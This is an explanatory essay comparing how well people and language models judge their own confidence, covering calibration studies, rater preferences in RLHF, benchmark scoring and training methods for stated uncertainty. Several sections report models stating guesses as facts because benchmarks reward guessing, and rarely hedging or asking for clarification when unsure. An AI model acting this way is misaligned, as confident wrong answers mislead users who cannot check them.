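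Cash and colleagues conclude that models may be slightly more sensitive than people, because models did better in 10 of 28 comparisons of AUROC and worse in only four. But half of those comparisons pool everyone's answers, which puts people at a disadvantage. If a cautious person gives her right answers 60% confidence and a bold one gives his wrong answers 90%, pooling their answers lowers the AUROC even if each ranks their own answers perfectly. Runs of the same chatbot differ much less in how they use the scale. In the 14 comparisons that calculated AUROC separately for each person or run, models did better in four, worse in four and about equally well in six.

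People's low AUROCs on the last two tasks are also unsurprising. They got 52% of the answers right, and guessing would have given 50%, so they had very little knowledge for their confidence to reflect. These two tasks therefore show little about how well people judge their answers when they have some basis for them.

*The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) gave five confidence tasks to 69 people and eight somewhat newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main finding is that a single model's performance can be uneven across tasks. One model had the highest score of any model on one task, 88 out of 100, and the lowest on another, 41.

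### Confidence before and after a task

In the last three tasks, people and chatbots also estimated their scores in advance, after a short practice round with feedback. The table shows how far off their estimates were, on average, before and after the main task.

| | Sketches (out of 20) | Trivia (out of 22) | University (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 → 2.4 | 3.5 → 3.7 | 4.8 → 4.3 |
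| ChatGPT | 1.5 → 3.7 | 3.4 → 3.4 | 6.4 → 6.6 |
| Gemini | 9.1 → 13.5 | 4.9 → 6.7 | 1.6 → 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | Not tested | 2.2 → 1.4 | 1.1 → 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku | Not tested | 2.5 → 2.1 | 4.0 → 3.6 |

People and some of the models improved their estimates of their own performance, although Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations. People improved significantly on the sketches, marginally on the university questions and not at all on the trivia. Haiku improved on both of its tasks and Sonnet on one of its two, but ChatGPT and Gemini never improved. After recognizing fewer than one sketch in 20 on average, Gemini raised its estimate from 10 to 14.

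This is only a weak version of the correction test, because people and models had now done the main task but had not learned which answers were right. A person may remember struggling with most of the sketches. Cash and colleagues suggest that models lack such experiences, but a chatbot can reread its own answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that just seeing its own answer made Gemma overconfident in it. The same effect might explain why ChatGPT's and Gemini's estimates rose, though Cash and colleagues did not test this.

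People's estimates were also inconsistent. The confidence scale for each trivia answer started at 50%, so their ratings implied at least 11 right answers out of 22. Yet afterwards they estimated that they had got 9.7 right, which is worse than guessing. People may therefore not have a single level of confidence that both kinds of estimate measure.

### Hard questions and tricky questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the *hard-easy effect*. It can arise without any bias towards thinking well of oneself. Suppose a person gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, but her confidence falls only half as much as her accuracy, from 80% to 60%. She would be 10 points underconfident on the easy questions and 10 points overconfident on the hard ones. The limits of the scale add to the effect. Someone who is guessing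 between two options can't rate her confidence below 50%, so any error in her rating makes her look overconfident.

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people rated their confidence in individual answers. They were right on 81% of the answers they felt certain about and 54% of those they rated at 50%. On average, they overestimated their accuracy by four percentage points, while models of similar accuracy overestimated theirs by far more. The models were about as overconfident as people when they claimed to be certain, but their overconfidence did not shrink in the same way as they became less sure. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the confidence of three models, including GPT-4o, was less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

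In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued that researchers had produced much of people's apparent overconfidence by choosing tricky questions. In their account, someone who does not know which of two German cities is larger looks for a cue, such as whether only one of them has a team in the top football league. If the city with the team is larger in 80% of such pairs among German cities in general, she will be 80% confident. On randomly chosen pairs, she will also be right 80% of the time. But quiz writers favor surprising answers. If the cue is right for only 60% of the pairs in a quiz, she will be 20 points overconfident, even though she has judged the cue correctly.

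Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this with students in Germany. On ordinary general knowledge questions, the students were 67% confident on average and got 53% right. On pairs of cities drawn at random, they were 71% confident and got 72% right. Even on the general knowledge questions, the overconfidence disappeared when students estimated how many they had got right instead of rating each answer. Cash and colleagues measured calibration with such estimates, so their finding that people are fairly well calibrated may not apply to confidence in single answers.

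Random selection does not always remove overconfidence. In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky reported that people comparing randomly chosen US states were still overconfident on some subjects, such as which state had the higher high-school graduation rate. Gigerenzer's argument therefore explains part of human overconfidence but probably not all of it.

The same argument applies to AI benchmarks, many of which developers deliberately make hard for models. For example, the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions released in 2025, screened out questions that were too easy for leading models. A model could be well calibrated on the questions people usually ask and still look very overconfident on questions selected this way. The problem is smaller for later models, since the makers did not select questions based on those models' mistakes.

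A high calibration error on such a benchmark shows that a model did not lower its confidence enough for unusually hard questions. People also made this mistake on Koriat's deceptive questions. Anyone who excuses people's overconfidence because researchers chose unrepresentative questions should excuse models' overconfidence for the same reason.

### Forecasts that events later settle

Forecasting largely avoids this problem because the answers are still unknown when the questions are chosen, so no one can select questions by whether forecasters will get them wrong. Cash and colleagues' football task included every game in the week. People's average estimate of their success (59%) was close to their actual success (61%), as expected from Gigerenzer's argument.

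The forecasting platform Metaculus has run contests in which AI programs and teams of professional forecasters give probabilities for the same future events. The professionals won the contests in 2024 and early 2025, but those results are too old to show how people compare with current models.

Such contests meet Cabitza and Colombo's demand not to compare a well-supported person with a bare model, since both sides are teams. But a forecasting score depends on knowledge as well as on calibration and sensitivity. A program may score well because it is good at finding and interpreting news, good at judging its own uncertainty, or both. Forecasting contests are therefore better evidence about accuracy, as the accuracy test defines it, than about where the confidence comes from.

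### Conflicting results in medicine

Griot and colleagues (2025) tested language models on MetaMedQA, a multiple-choice test in which some questions have no right option and others are unanswerable, and concluded that the models lack the metacognition needed for reliable medical reasoning. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, explains that models could do well on the standard questions and still fail to notice these problems.

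Nazzal reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test, which used 45 invented patients whose memory problems came from either Alzheimer-type decline or depression. The evidence was strong for some patients and weak, conflicting or incomplete for others. Each description appeared in three formats, making 135 trials, of which 108 had a right answer. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, got 93.5% of these 108 right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.876.

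That AUROC is based on only seven errors. Five of them came from patients with moderate signs of Alzheimer's and competing signs of depression, for whom the model was right 44% of the time and 73% confident. Since each patient appeared three times, all seven errors could have come from as few as three patients. The model's confidence fell by about five points when information was missing but did not fall significantly when the evidence conflicted. The second result resembles Koriat's finding that people felt no less sure when deceptive questions had drawn many different wrong answers. Nazzal's task had two alternatives, which made it possible to calculate an M-ratio of about 0.31. The model's confidence therefore reflected much less information than its diagnoses did, although the M-ratio also depends on very few errors.

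*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) gave the same model, along with the much stronger GPT-5.5, the test that Griot and colleagues had used.

| | Nazzal's invented patients | MetaMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano: accuracy | 93.5% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano: average confidence | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano: AUROC | 0.876 | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.5: accuracy | 100% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.5: average confidence | 78.6% | 91.2% |
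| GPT-5.5: AUROC | Undefined (no errors) | 0.819 |

The two conclusions conflict mainly because the tests differ. GPT-4.1 nano was underconfident on the easier test and very overconfident on the harder one, because its average confidence hardly changed while its accuracy fell by 37 points. GPT-5.5 was more confident on the test where it scored lower. The tests also differ in format and content, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

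GPT-5.5 recognized 68% of the questions with a missing answer and 56% of the unanswerable ones, while GPT-4.1 nano recognized 19% and 26%. The failure that Griot and colleagues found is therefore much smaller in a stronger model, but it persists. These newer experiments didn't give the questions to doctors, so they don't show whether people would have done better.

Studies of older models also show that results depend heavily on how researchers measure confidence. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, 12 models stated an average confidence of 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* likewise found that models stated more than 80% confidence whether or not they were right, but their token probabilities were significantly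 more likely to exceed 80% for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Rating scales and subjects

The choice of scale affects stated confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. The ratings clustered on a few round numbers. Gemini rated 68% of its answers at exactly 100, and 79% of those were right. People who said they were certain were right at a similar rate, 81%, though they answered different questions.

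Dai and Wang then changed the scale. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better on a 0 to 20 scale than on a 0 to 100 scale. The separation was much worse on a 60 to 100 scale, because the models kept using numbers near the top instead of spreading their ratings over the new range. Even lowering the maximum from 100 to 97 made every model's confidence slightly less informative.

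The size of these effects is uncertain. Dai and Wang calculate both d′ and meta-d′ for their M-ratios from how confidence relates to correctness, and Cacioli withdrew his own M-ratios because he had used this approach. Dai and Wang also split ratings into high and low at a fixed point, such as 90% of the maximum, and the number of ratings above that point varies by scale. The shift in how models use the numbers is therefore easier to trust than the exact gain from a scale of 0 to 20.

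The choice of scale doesn't affect whether an answer is true, so these results count against models on the relevance test. But psychologists have long known that a scale's endpoints and number of points affect people's ratings too. The scale may also have affected the comparison by Cash and colleagues, who used a range of 50 to 100 for three of their five tasks. If a high minimum impaired their chatbots' ratings as much as it did those of Dai and Wang's models, the comparison underestimated how well those chatbots can rate their own answers.

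How well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also varies by subject. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), 33 models answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Average AUROC was 0.75 on applied and professional subjects and 0.66 on both natural science and formal reasoning. Applied subjects had the lowest average accuracy of the six subject groups, so their high AUROC does not simply reflect easier questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC was 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49, about chance, on natural science. Such profiles of individual models are mostly unreliable, however, because many are based on only a few errors.

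Twenty of these models had also taken a test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer. A model's performance on that test did not predict how informative its 0-to-100 confidence ratings were (rank correlation 0.00). Three Gemma 3 models passed the keep-or-withdraw test, but their numerical ratings were close to useless. The two tests also used different questions, so the response format alone may not explain the mismatch.

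Cacioli also examined whether newer models judged their own answers better or simply made fewer confident mistakes. AUROC, the usual measure of this judgment, rose from 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.80 for Opus 4.5. On questions that Opus 4.1 had confidently answered wrong and Opus 4.5 still got wrong, average confidence fell from 89% to 81%, which suggests better judgment. AUROC rose more between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, from 0.57 to 0.77. But Gemma 4 corrected 83% of the earlier model's confident errors and was about as confident as before in the rest, so its higher AUROC is not clear evidence of better judgment.

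### Is a model's confidence about itself?

A model could do well on all these tests if its confidence reflected only how hard the questions generally are. To pass the test of self-information, its confidence must contain information about its own chances that does not apply equally to other models. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 models for such information, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six sets of questions on general knowledge, exam subjects, law, mathematics and scientific programming. In the main version of the test, each model predicted, yes or no, whether it could answer a question before trying it.

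They then compared models in pairs. Suppose Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't. If each is judging its own ability, Claude should do better than Gemini on such questions. But both may be judging how hard the question is in general, with Claude more willing to say yes. In that case, their disagreement doesn't predict which will do better.

The results mostly fit the second explanation. Moran and Whiting measured how closely differences in confidence matched differences in performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average was 0.04 for general knowledge and 0.03 for olympiad mathematics. Both relationships disappeared when the researchers compared only models with similar overall accuracy. If a weak model answers no to everything, its answers will seem to reflect that it is worse than a strong one, even without any information about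 particular questions.

One set of mathematical problems seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.07 remaining among models of similar accuracy. The relationship was significant only between models trained to reason and models without that training. Moran and Whiting found that the models trained to reason often solved the problem when asked whether they could. They excluded such answers from self-knowledge because they wanted to know whether a model can judge its ability without using it. For a user's purposes, though, trying a problem is a good way for a model to find out whether it can solve it.

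For each set, they also asked one or two models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and measured how well the share of yes answers predicted success. They compared this with how well the average judgment of all the models predicted it.

| Questions | Model | AUROC of its own judgment | AUROC of the average judgment of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
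| Exam subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The average judgment predicted a model's success at least about as well as the model's own judgment in every case. But averaging removes random errors, so this could happen even if a model's own judgment contained private information. A better test would check whether the model's own judgment adds anything to the average. The pairwise comparisons are closer to that test, and they showed almost no sign of private information.

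A yes-or-no answer also leaves out information that a model may have. Moran and Whiting trained a simple program to predict success from features of the text a model wrote while deciding, such as its length and words like "maybe" and "stuck". On three of the six sets, the program did better than the model's own repeated judgments. On the legal questions, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for Gemini Flash's own judgment. Cacioli found that yes-or-no choices do not predict the quality of numerical ratings. For both reasons, the negative result may not apply to every form of confidence.

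The result need not conflict with the work of Felix Binder and colleagues, who found evidence that models can have private information about themselves. They trained one model to predict features of its own responses to hypothetical prompts and trained a second model on the first one's actual behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model predicted it, at least on simple tasks. But a model that can predict it will answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia may still be unable to identify Canberra as the correct answer. Binder and colleagues also trained their models to predict themselves, while Moran and Whiting tested models without such training.

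People do not always pass a test like Binder's either. In a 2000 study by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a flower at an upcoming charity sale, but only 43% did. The students predicted that 56% of their peers would buy one, which was much more accurate even though they knew more about themselves than about their peers. But the study compared overall rates and did not test whether students could tell which of them would buy a flower.

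People have done better than models at judging their own knowledge. In the 1986 study by Nelson and colleagues, a student's own feeling of knowing predicted her later performance better than the average feeling of other students did. In Moran and Whiting's study, the average judgment of all the models was usually better than a model's own judgment. Averaging should have helped the other students' feelings as much as it helped the models' judgments, so this difference is some of the best evidence that people's confidence is more grounded in at least one respect.

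The two experiments differ in ways that favour people, however. Nelson's students had already searched their memories and failed to find the answer, while the models had to judge before trying. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma evaluates an answer after producing it, and Moran and Whiting's test could not detect such an evaluation. The students had also led different lives and studied different subjects, so each had distinctive knowledge to report. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their knowledge is less distinctive. Even people and ChatGPT tended to be confident about the same words in Cash and colleagues' sketching task, with a correlation of 0.88. A fairer test would let people and models attempt each question first, and would compare each model with others that had learned from substantially different text.

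## Using human confidence as the standard for training and judging models

In direct comparisons, neither human nor model confidence was consistently better, which weakens the case for training models to copy human confidence. Few people try to do so. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 papers on how language models express uncertainty in words or numbers. The main methods either ask a model for its confidence or generate confidence targets and train the model towards them. Neither method requires people to rate their own confidence in the same answers.

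Human judgment sets the standard less directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters' choices affect how readily a model hedges. When a model writes "probably", researchers often use people's interpretations of the word to convert it into a number they can score. People also decide whether to believe a model's answers, and that judgment matters most to those who build or sell models.

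### What raters reward

In RLHF, developers show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like a response. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The rater never has to say how likely a response is to be right. If raters dislike reading "I'm not sure", the language model learns to avoid the phrase even where it would be accurate.

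In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found signs of this in models that are now old. They examined the human choices used to train one publicly available reward model. Hedges such as "maybe" appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. They also slightly preferred plain text to text with phrases such as "I'm certain".

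The reward model's scores implied a much stronger preference than the raters showed. Zhou and colleagues used it to score questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Reward models are usually designed so that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is the difference between their scores. The difference of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would mean that people prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time, far more often than the raters did. But the replies stopped before giving an answer ("I think it's"), so the reward model was scoring text unlike its training data.

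Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after RLHF. The earlier versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the later versions did the reverse. This fits the idea that raters cause overconfidence. But people who hedge often know less, so raters may have rejected some hedged responses because the content was worse. A cleaner test would be to show raters the same answer with and without the hedge.

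More recent studies show that models still rarely express doubt, though the studies do not attribute this to raters. Ulmer and colleagues cite a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a person described a puzzle piece and a model had to pick it out from 24. As the descriptions went from very detailed to vague, errors by GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rose from 0% to 77%. When the researchers asked for the models' uncertainty separately, it also rose, from the equivalent of an even choice among about four pieces to one among about 16. Yet GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of turns and GPT-5, which asked most often, on 16.7%.

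### People judging a model's answers

An ordinary user can't see a model's token probabilities and has to judge an answer from its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much information about the model's confidence users miss as a result in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In their main experiments, 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers chose questions on which the model's internal confidence ranged evenly from low to high, so the models were wrong more often than usual, on 37% to 50% of the questions.

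The first experiment used the explanations that the models gave by default.

| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of people's confidence in its answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they overestimated the accuracy of the models' exam answers. Most participants had no expertise in the exam subjects, so they had little to judge by except how convincing the explanation was.

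In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People sensibly trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure", but they also trusted longer explanations more. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The extra text did not help people spot errors, as their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. People seem to have been more confident simply because there was more text, much as Koriat's participants were more confident when more came to mind.

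Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers where it already did, for example where "I am not sure" accompanied an answer in which the model had low confidence. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, although it still fell short of the model's own. This was a simulation based on existing ratings, and participants did not use a system that worked this way.

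Better confidence did not lead to better decisions. Matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the exam questions more accurate. When people overruled the model in these experiments, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is useful to someone who can check the answer or ask an expert, but these participants could do neither.

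Hedging can help people reject an AI's errors, but its main danger is that people also defer to badly placed hedges. In the puzzle study, Poelitz and colleagues had 210 people judge an AI partner's recorded moves, and most of them could not see the partner's board. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and hedged only on wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones. But the researchers had used the answer key to decide where to hedge. The AI's own uncertainty identified its errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC about 0.55). When the researchers placed hedges according to that uncertainty, people deferred to them without making better decisions.

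People also treat unhedged statements as confident. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones. Other participants played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI helper. They learned the result of each decision, but this feedback corrected their trust slowly and incompletely. For one group, the helper was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Its wording matched its accuracy perfectly after that, but these players made the right decision in only 86% of the later rounds, compared with 98% for players whose helper had at first been too cautious.

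These judgments of how much to believe a model are a poor standard for the model's own confidence. A developer who rewarded a model for being believed would reward long explanations and plain assertions. People's belief also contained less information about the truth than the model already had.

### Copying people or predicting the outcome

A developer could train a model's stated confidence directly by rewarding the model for matching people's confidence or for predicting whether its answers are right.

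The second option can use the Brier score, the squared error by which weather services score forecasts. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

Multiplying this out gives *p* − 2*pq* + *q*², which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The model's choice of *q* affects only the first term, which is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. The developer doesn't need to know *p*, because she can score each answer as right or wrong and average the penalties over many answers.

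If the developer trains the model to match people, the penalty is (*q* − *h*)², where *q* is the model's confidence and *h* is the confidence people report. This penalty is smallest when *q* equals *h*, regardless of how often the answers are right. Suppose people are 80% confident in a certain kind of answer, but both they and the model are right 60% of the time. The model learns to report 80%, which reproduces people's 20-point error. Its expected Brier penalty is then 0.28, compared with 0.24 if it reported 60%. Collecting more human ratings would only make the model reproduce the error more exactly.

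Even well-calibrated people's confidence is a poor standard for a model, because it reflects what they know rather than what the model knows. Imagine a test with equal numbers of questions about local sport and chemistry. People get 90% of the sport questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right, and their confidence matches those rates exactly. If the model gets 50% of the sport questions and 90% of the chemistry questions right, copying their confidence would make it overconfident about sport and underconfident about chemistry.

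| How the model sets its confidence | Sport (model right 50% of the time) | Chemistry (model right 90% of the time) | ECE | AUROC | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies perfectly calibrated people | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Says the same for every question | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| States its own success rate | 50% | 90% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

The copied confidence is worse than a constant 70%, and a user would do better to trust the answers the model seemed less sure of. This example is extreme, since people and models often find the same questions hard, but real gaps can be just as large. In Cash and colleagues' sketching task, for example, copying people's accurate estimate of their own score would have made Gemini 1.5 Flash overconfident by nearly 60 points.

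Training on outcomes also has problems. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when *p* is zero, so a model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer and rating it at 0%. Developers therefore have to reward correct answers as well as accurate confidence. The method also needs an answer key, and what the model learns from one set of questions may not carry over fully to others, as Cacioli found when training a small Gemma model.

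### Tests that reward guessing

Many of the tests on which developers compete ignore confidence. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, this is a major reason why models state guesses as facts. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a chance *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

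Kalai asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. He and his colleagues also checked how ten influential benchmarks score the answer "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit, and the tenth gave it partial credit, though possibly less than for an answer containing invented facts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes discouraging guesses by putting a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions. A model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and declining earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right.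 With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering loses one point on average and the model should decline.

Researchers could repeat a test with different confidence thresholds to find out whether a model declines to answer at the right times, without asking it for a percentage. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It also avoids awkward responses in which a model gives its certainty about a date as 1/365.

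Students guess for the same reason, as the paper points out, and some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have discouraged guessing by penalizing wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues think that people learn the value of admitting doubt mostly outside school, while models are always being tested. If that is right, some of the difference between how people and models express doubt comes from what each has been rewarded for rather than from how well each understands the world.

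The paper makes an argument about incentives but does not test whether new scoring rules would change how developers train models. Such rules also would not prevent every error. A model that has learned a popular mistake and assigns it 95% confidence would still give that answer when the confidence threshold is 90%.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of knowledge in more than 40 subjects from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, does penalize wrong answers. When it launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The main measure in the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is a net score from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels a right one, so a model with equal numbers of each scores zero, and refusing to answer carries no penalty. This corresponds to a threshold of 50% in Kalai's scheme.

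The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by its total number of wrong answers, partial answers and non-answers. The rates for leading models differed greatly in October and November 2026.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
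| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 Astra figure comes from the firm's November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the other figures come from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The current results page also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, with a rate of 4%, so the same model can guess more or less readily depending on its settings.

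The hallucination rate is not a reliable measure of a model's self-knowledge. A model that refused every question would score 0%, and the third-lowest rate on the results page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards. A perfectly calibrated model that was 80% confident in every answer should answer every question under the net score. Its hallucination rate would then be 100%, because every question it didn't get right would be a wrong answer rather than a refusal.

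At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answers about 12% of questions incorrectly, more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. It guesses often, but this evidently hasn't kept it from ranking first.

Even a well-calibrated model can lose many right answers by declining more often. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model with a 25% error rate whose confidence is well calibrated but not very sensitive. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers. Scoring rules can change when a model answers, but withholding mainly wrong answers requires a more sensitive confidence signal.

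### Training a model to report its own confidence

A model's stated confidence often leaves out information that researchers can find inside the model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by rewarding a model when its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. They call this match faithful calibration, to distinguish it from factual calibration, in which stated confidence matches accuracy.

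One training method estimates a model's internal confidence from sampling agreement. The model writes several responses to the same prompt and attaches a confidence score to each sentence. A score is faithful if it is close to how consistently the model makes that claim across its responses. The training also rewards correct answers, factual calibration and the required format, so that the model doesn't become more faithful but less accurate.

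The method has a second layer, in which the model predicts what share of its scores are faithful. Suppose four of the five scores in a response are faithful, a share of 0.8. If the model predicted 0.6, its self-judgment is rated 1 − (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.96, and if it predicted 0.2, the rating is 0.64. Among responses that are more faithful than average, training gives extra weight to those with better self-judgment. The researchers trained on a single dataset and tested on ten tasks. Adding this layer improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, and the full method preserved the models' accuracy.

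This process uses no human confidence ratings, and faithfulness can be measured without an answer key. But a model that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital every time it is asked would be perfectly faithful if it claimed to be certain. The outcome-based part of the reward would instead push its stated confidence towards 0%. Faithful reporting gives users the information in the model, but training on outcomes is still necessary to correct that information.

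In the last stage, a second model replaces each confidence score with a suitable hedge and rewrites the response so that it reads naturally. Developers can change the style for a different audience without repeating the training. Human judges preferred the resulting language to the best earlier method's in 96% of comparisons, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. They judged only how the model expressed its doubt, whereas in RLHF a rater who dislikes a hedge can also change how much doubt the model expresses.

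### Where people remain the standard

The best argument for a human standard concerns the meanings of words. A model that is 70% sure can say "likely" only if its readers take the word to mean something near 70%, and only human usage determines whether they do. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) measured this usage for 14 phrases. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was.

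The researchers then scored each model's reading by the share of people who had chosen the same number. If 30% of people read "likely" as 70%, a model that also gives 70% scores 0.30. By this measure, seven of ten models read the phrases much as people do. But when the statements could be fact-checked, the models confused the speaker's confidence with their own beliefs much more than people did. In June 2024, for example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two invented reports in which scientists called a claim "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but that a study suggests a "possible link" between early vaccination and an increased risk of autism. The vaccination claim deserves more doubt, but a headline about what scientists believe should convey how confident the scientists are.

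Human usage is a legitimate standard here, but an imprecise one. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A model can therefore choose the typical word for its confidence and still mislead a reader who understands that word differently. Adding a number would help, and people tend to prefer receiving numbers, although they prefer to express their own uncertainty in words.

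Ulmer and colleagues want models to go further and imitate some of the ways people communicate doubt. They also explain why people's hedges are hard to interpret. Someone may tell her manager, "You might have misunderstood this paragraph," when she is certain that he has. People also hedge to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. If a model copied these habits, its users couldn't tell whether "might" expressed doubt or politeness. Imitation can make a model more pleasant to talk to, but it shouldn't change how much doubt the model conveys about a fact.

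People are also hard to replace when no outcome will ever settle the question, such as whether an essay is persuasive or a compromise is fair. The Brier score cannot be used in these cases because it requires a known outcome. A developer could instead ask a group of qualified readers and train the model to predict what share of them will find the essay persuasive, such as 70%. The model would then be scored against the readers' verdicts and would not need to copy their confidence. This method is risky when a question does have a right answer, because people often agree on a wrong one, as they did on Koriat's deceptive questions.

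On some questions, one person is the final authority. If someone asks for "the pink piece" and there are two, only she knows which one she meant. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user asks about phones but means landlines. No amount of knowledge about the world would let the model determine which reading is right, so it should be unsure and ask.

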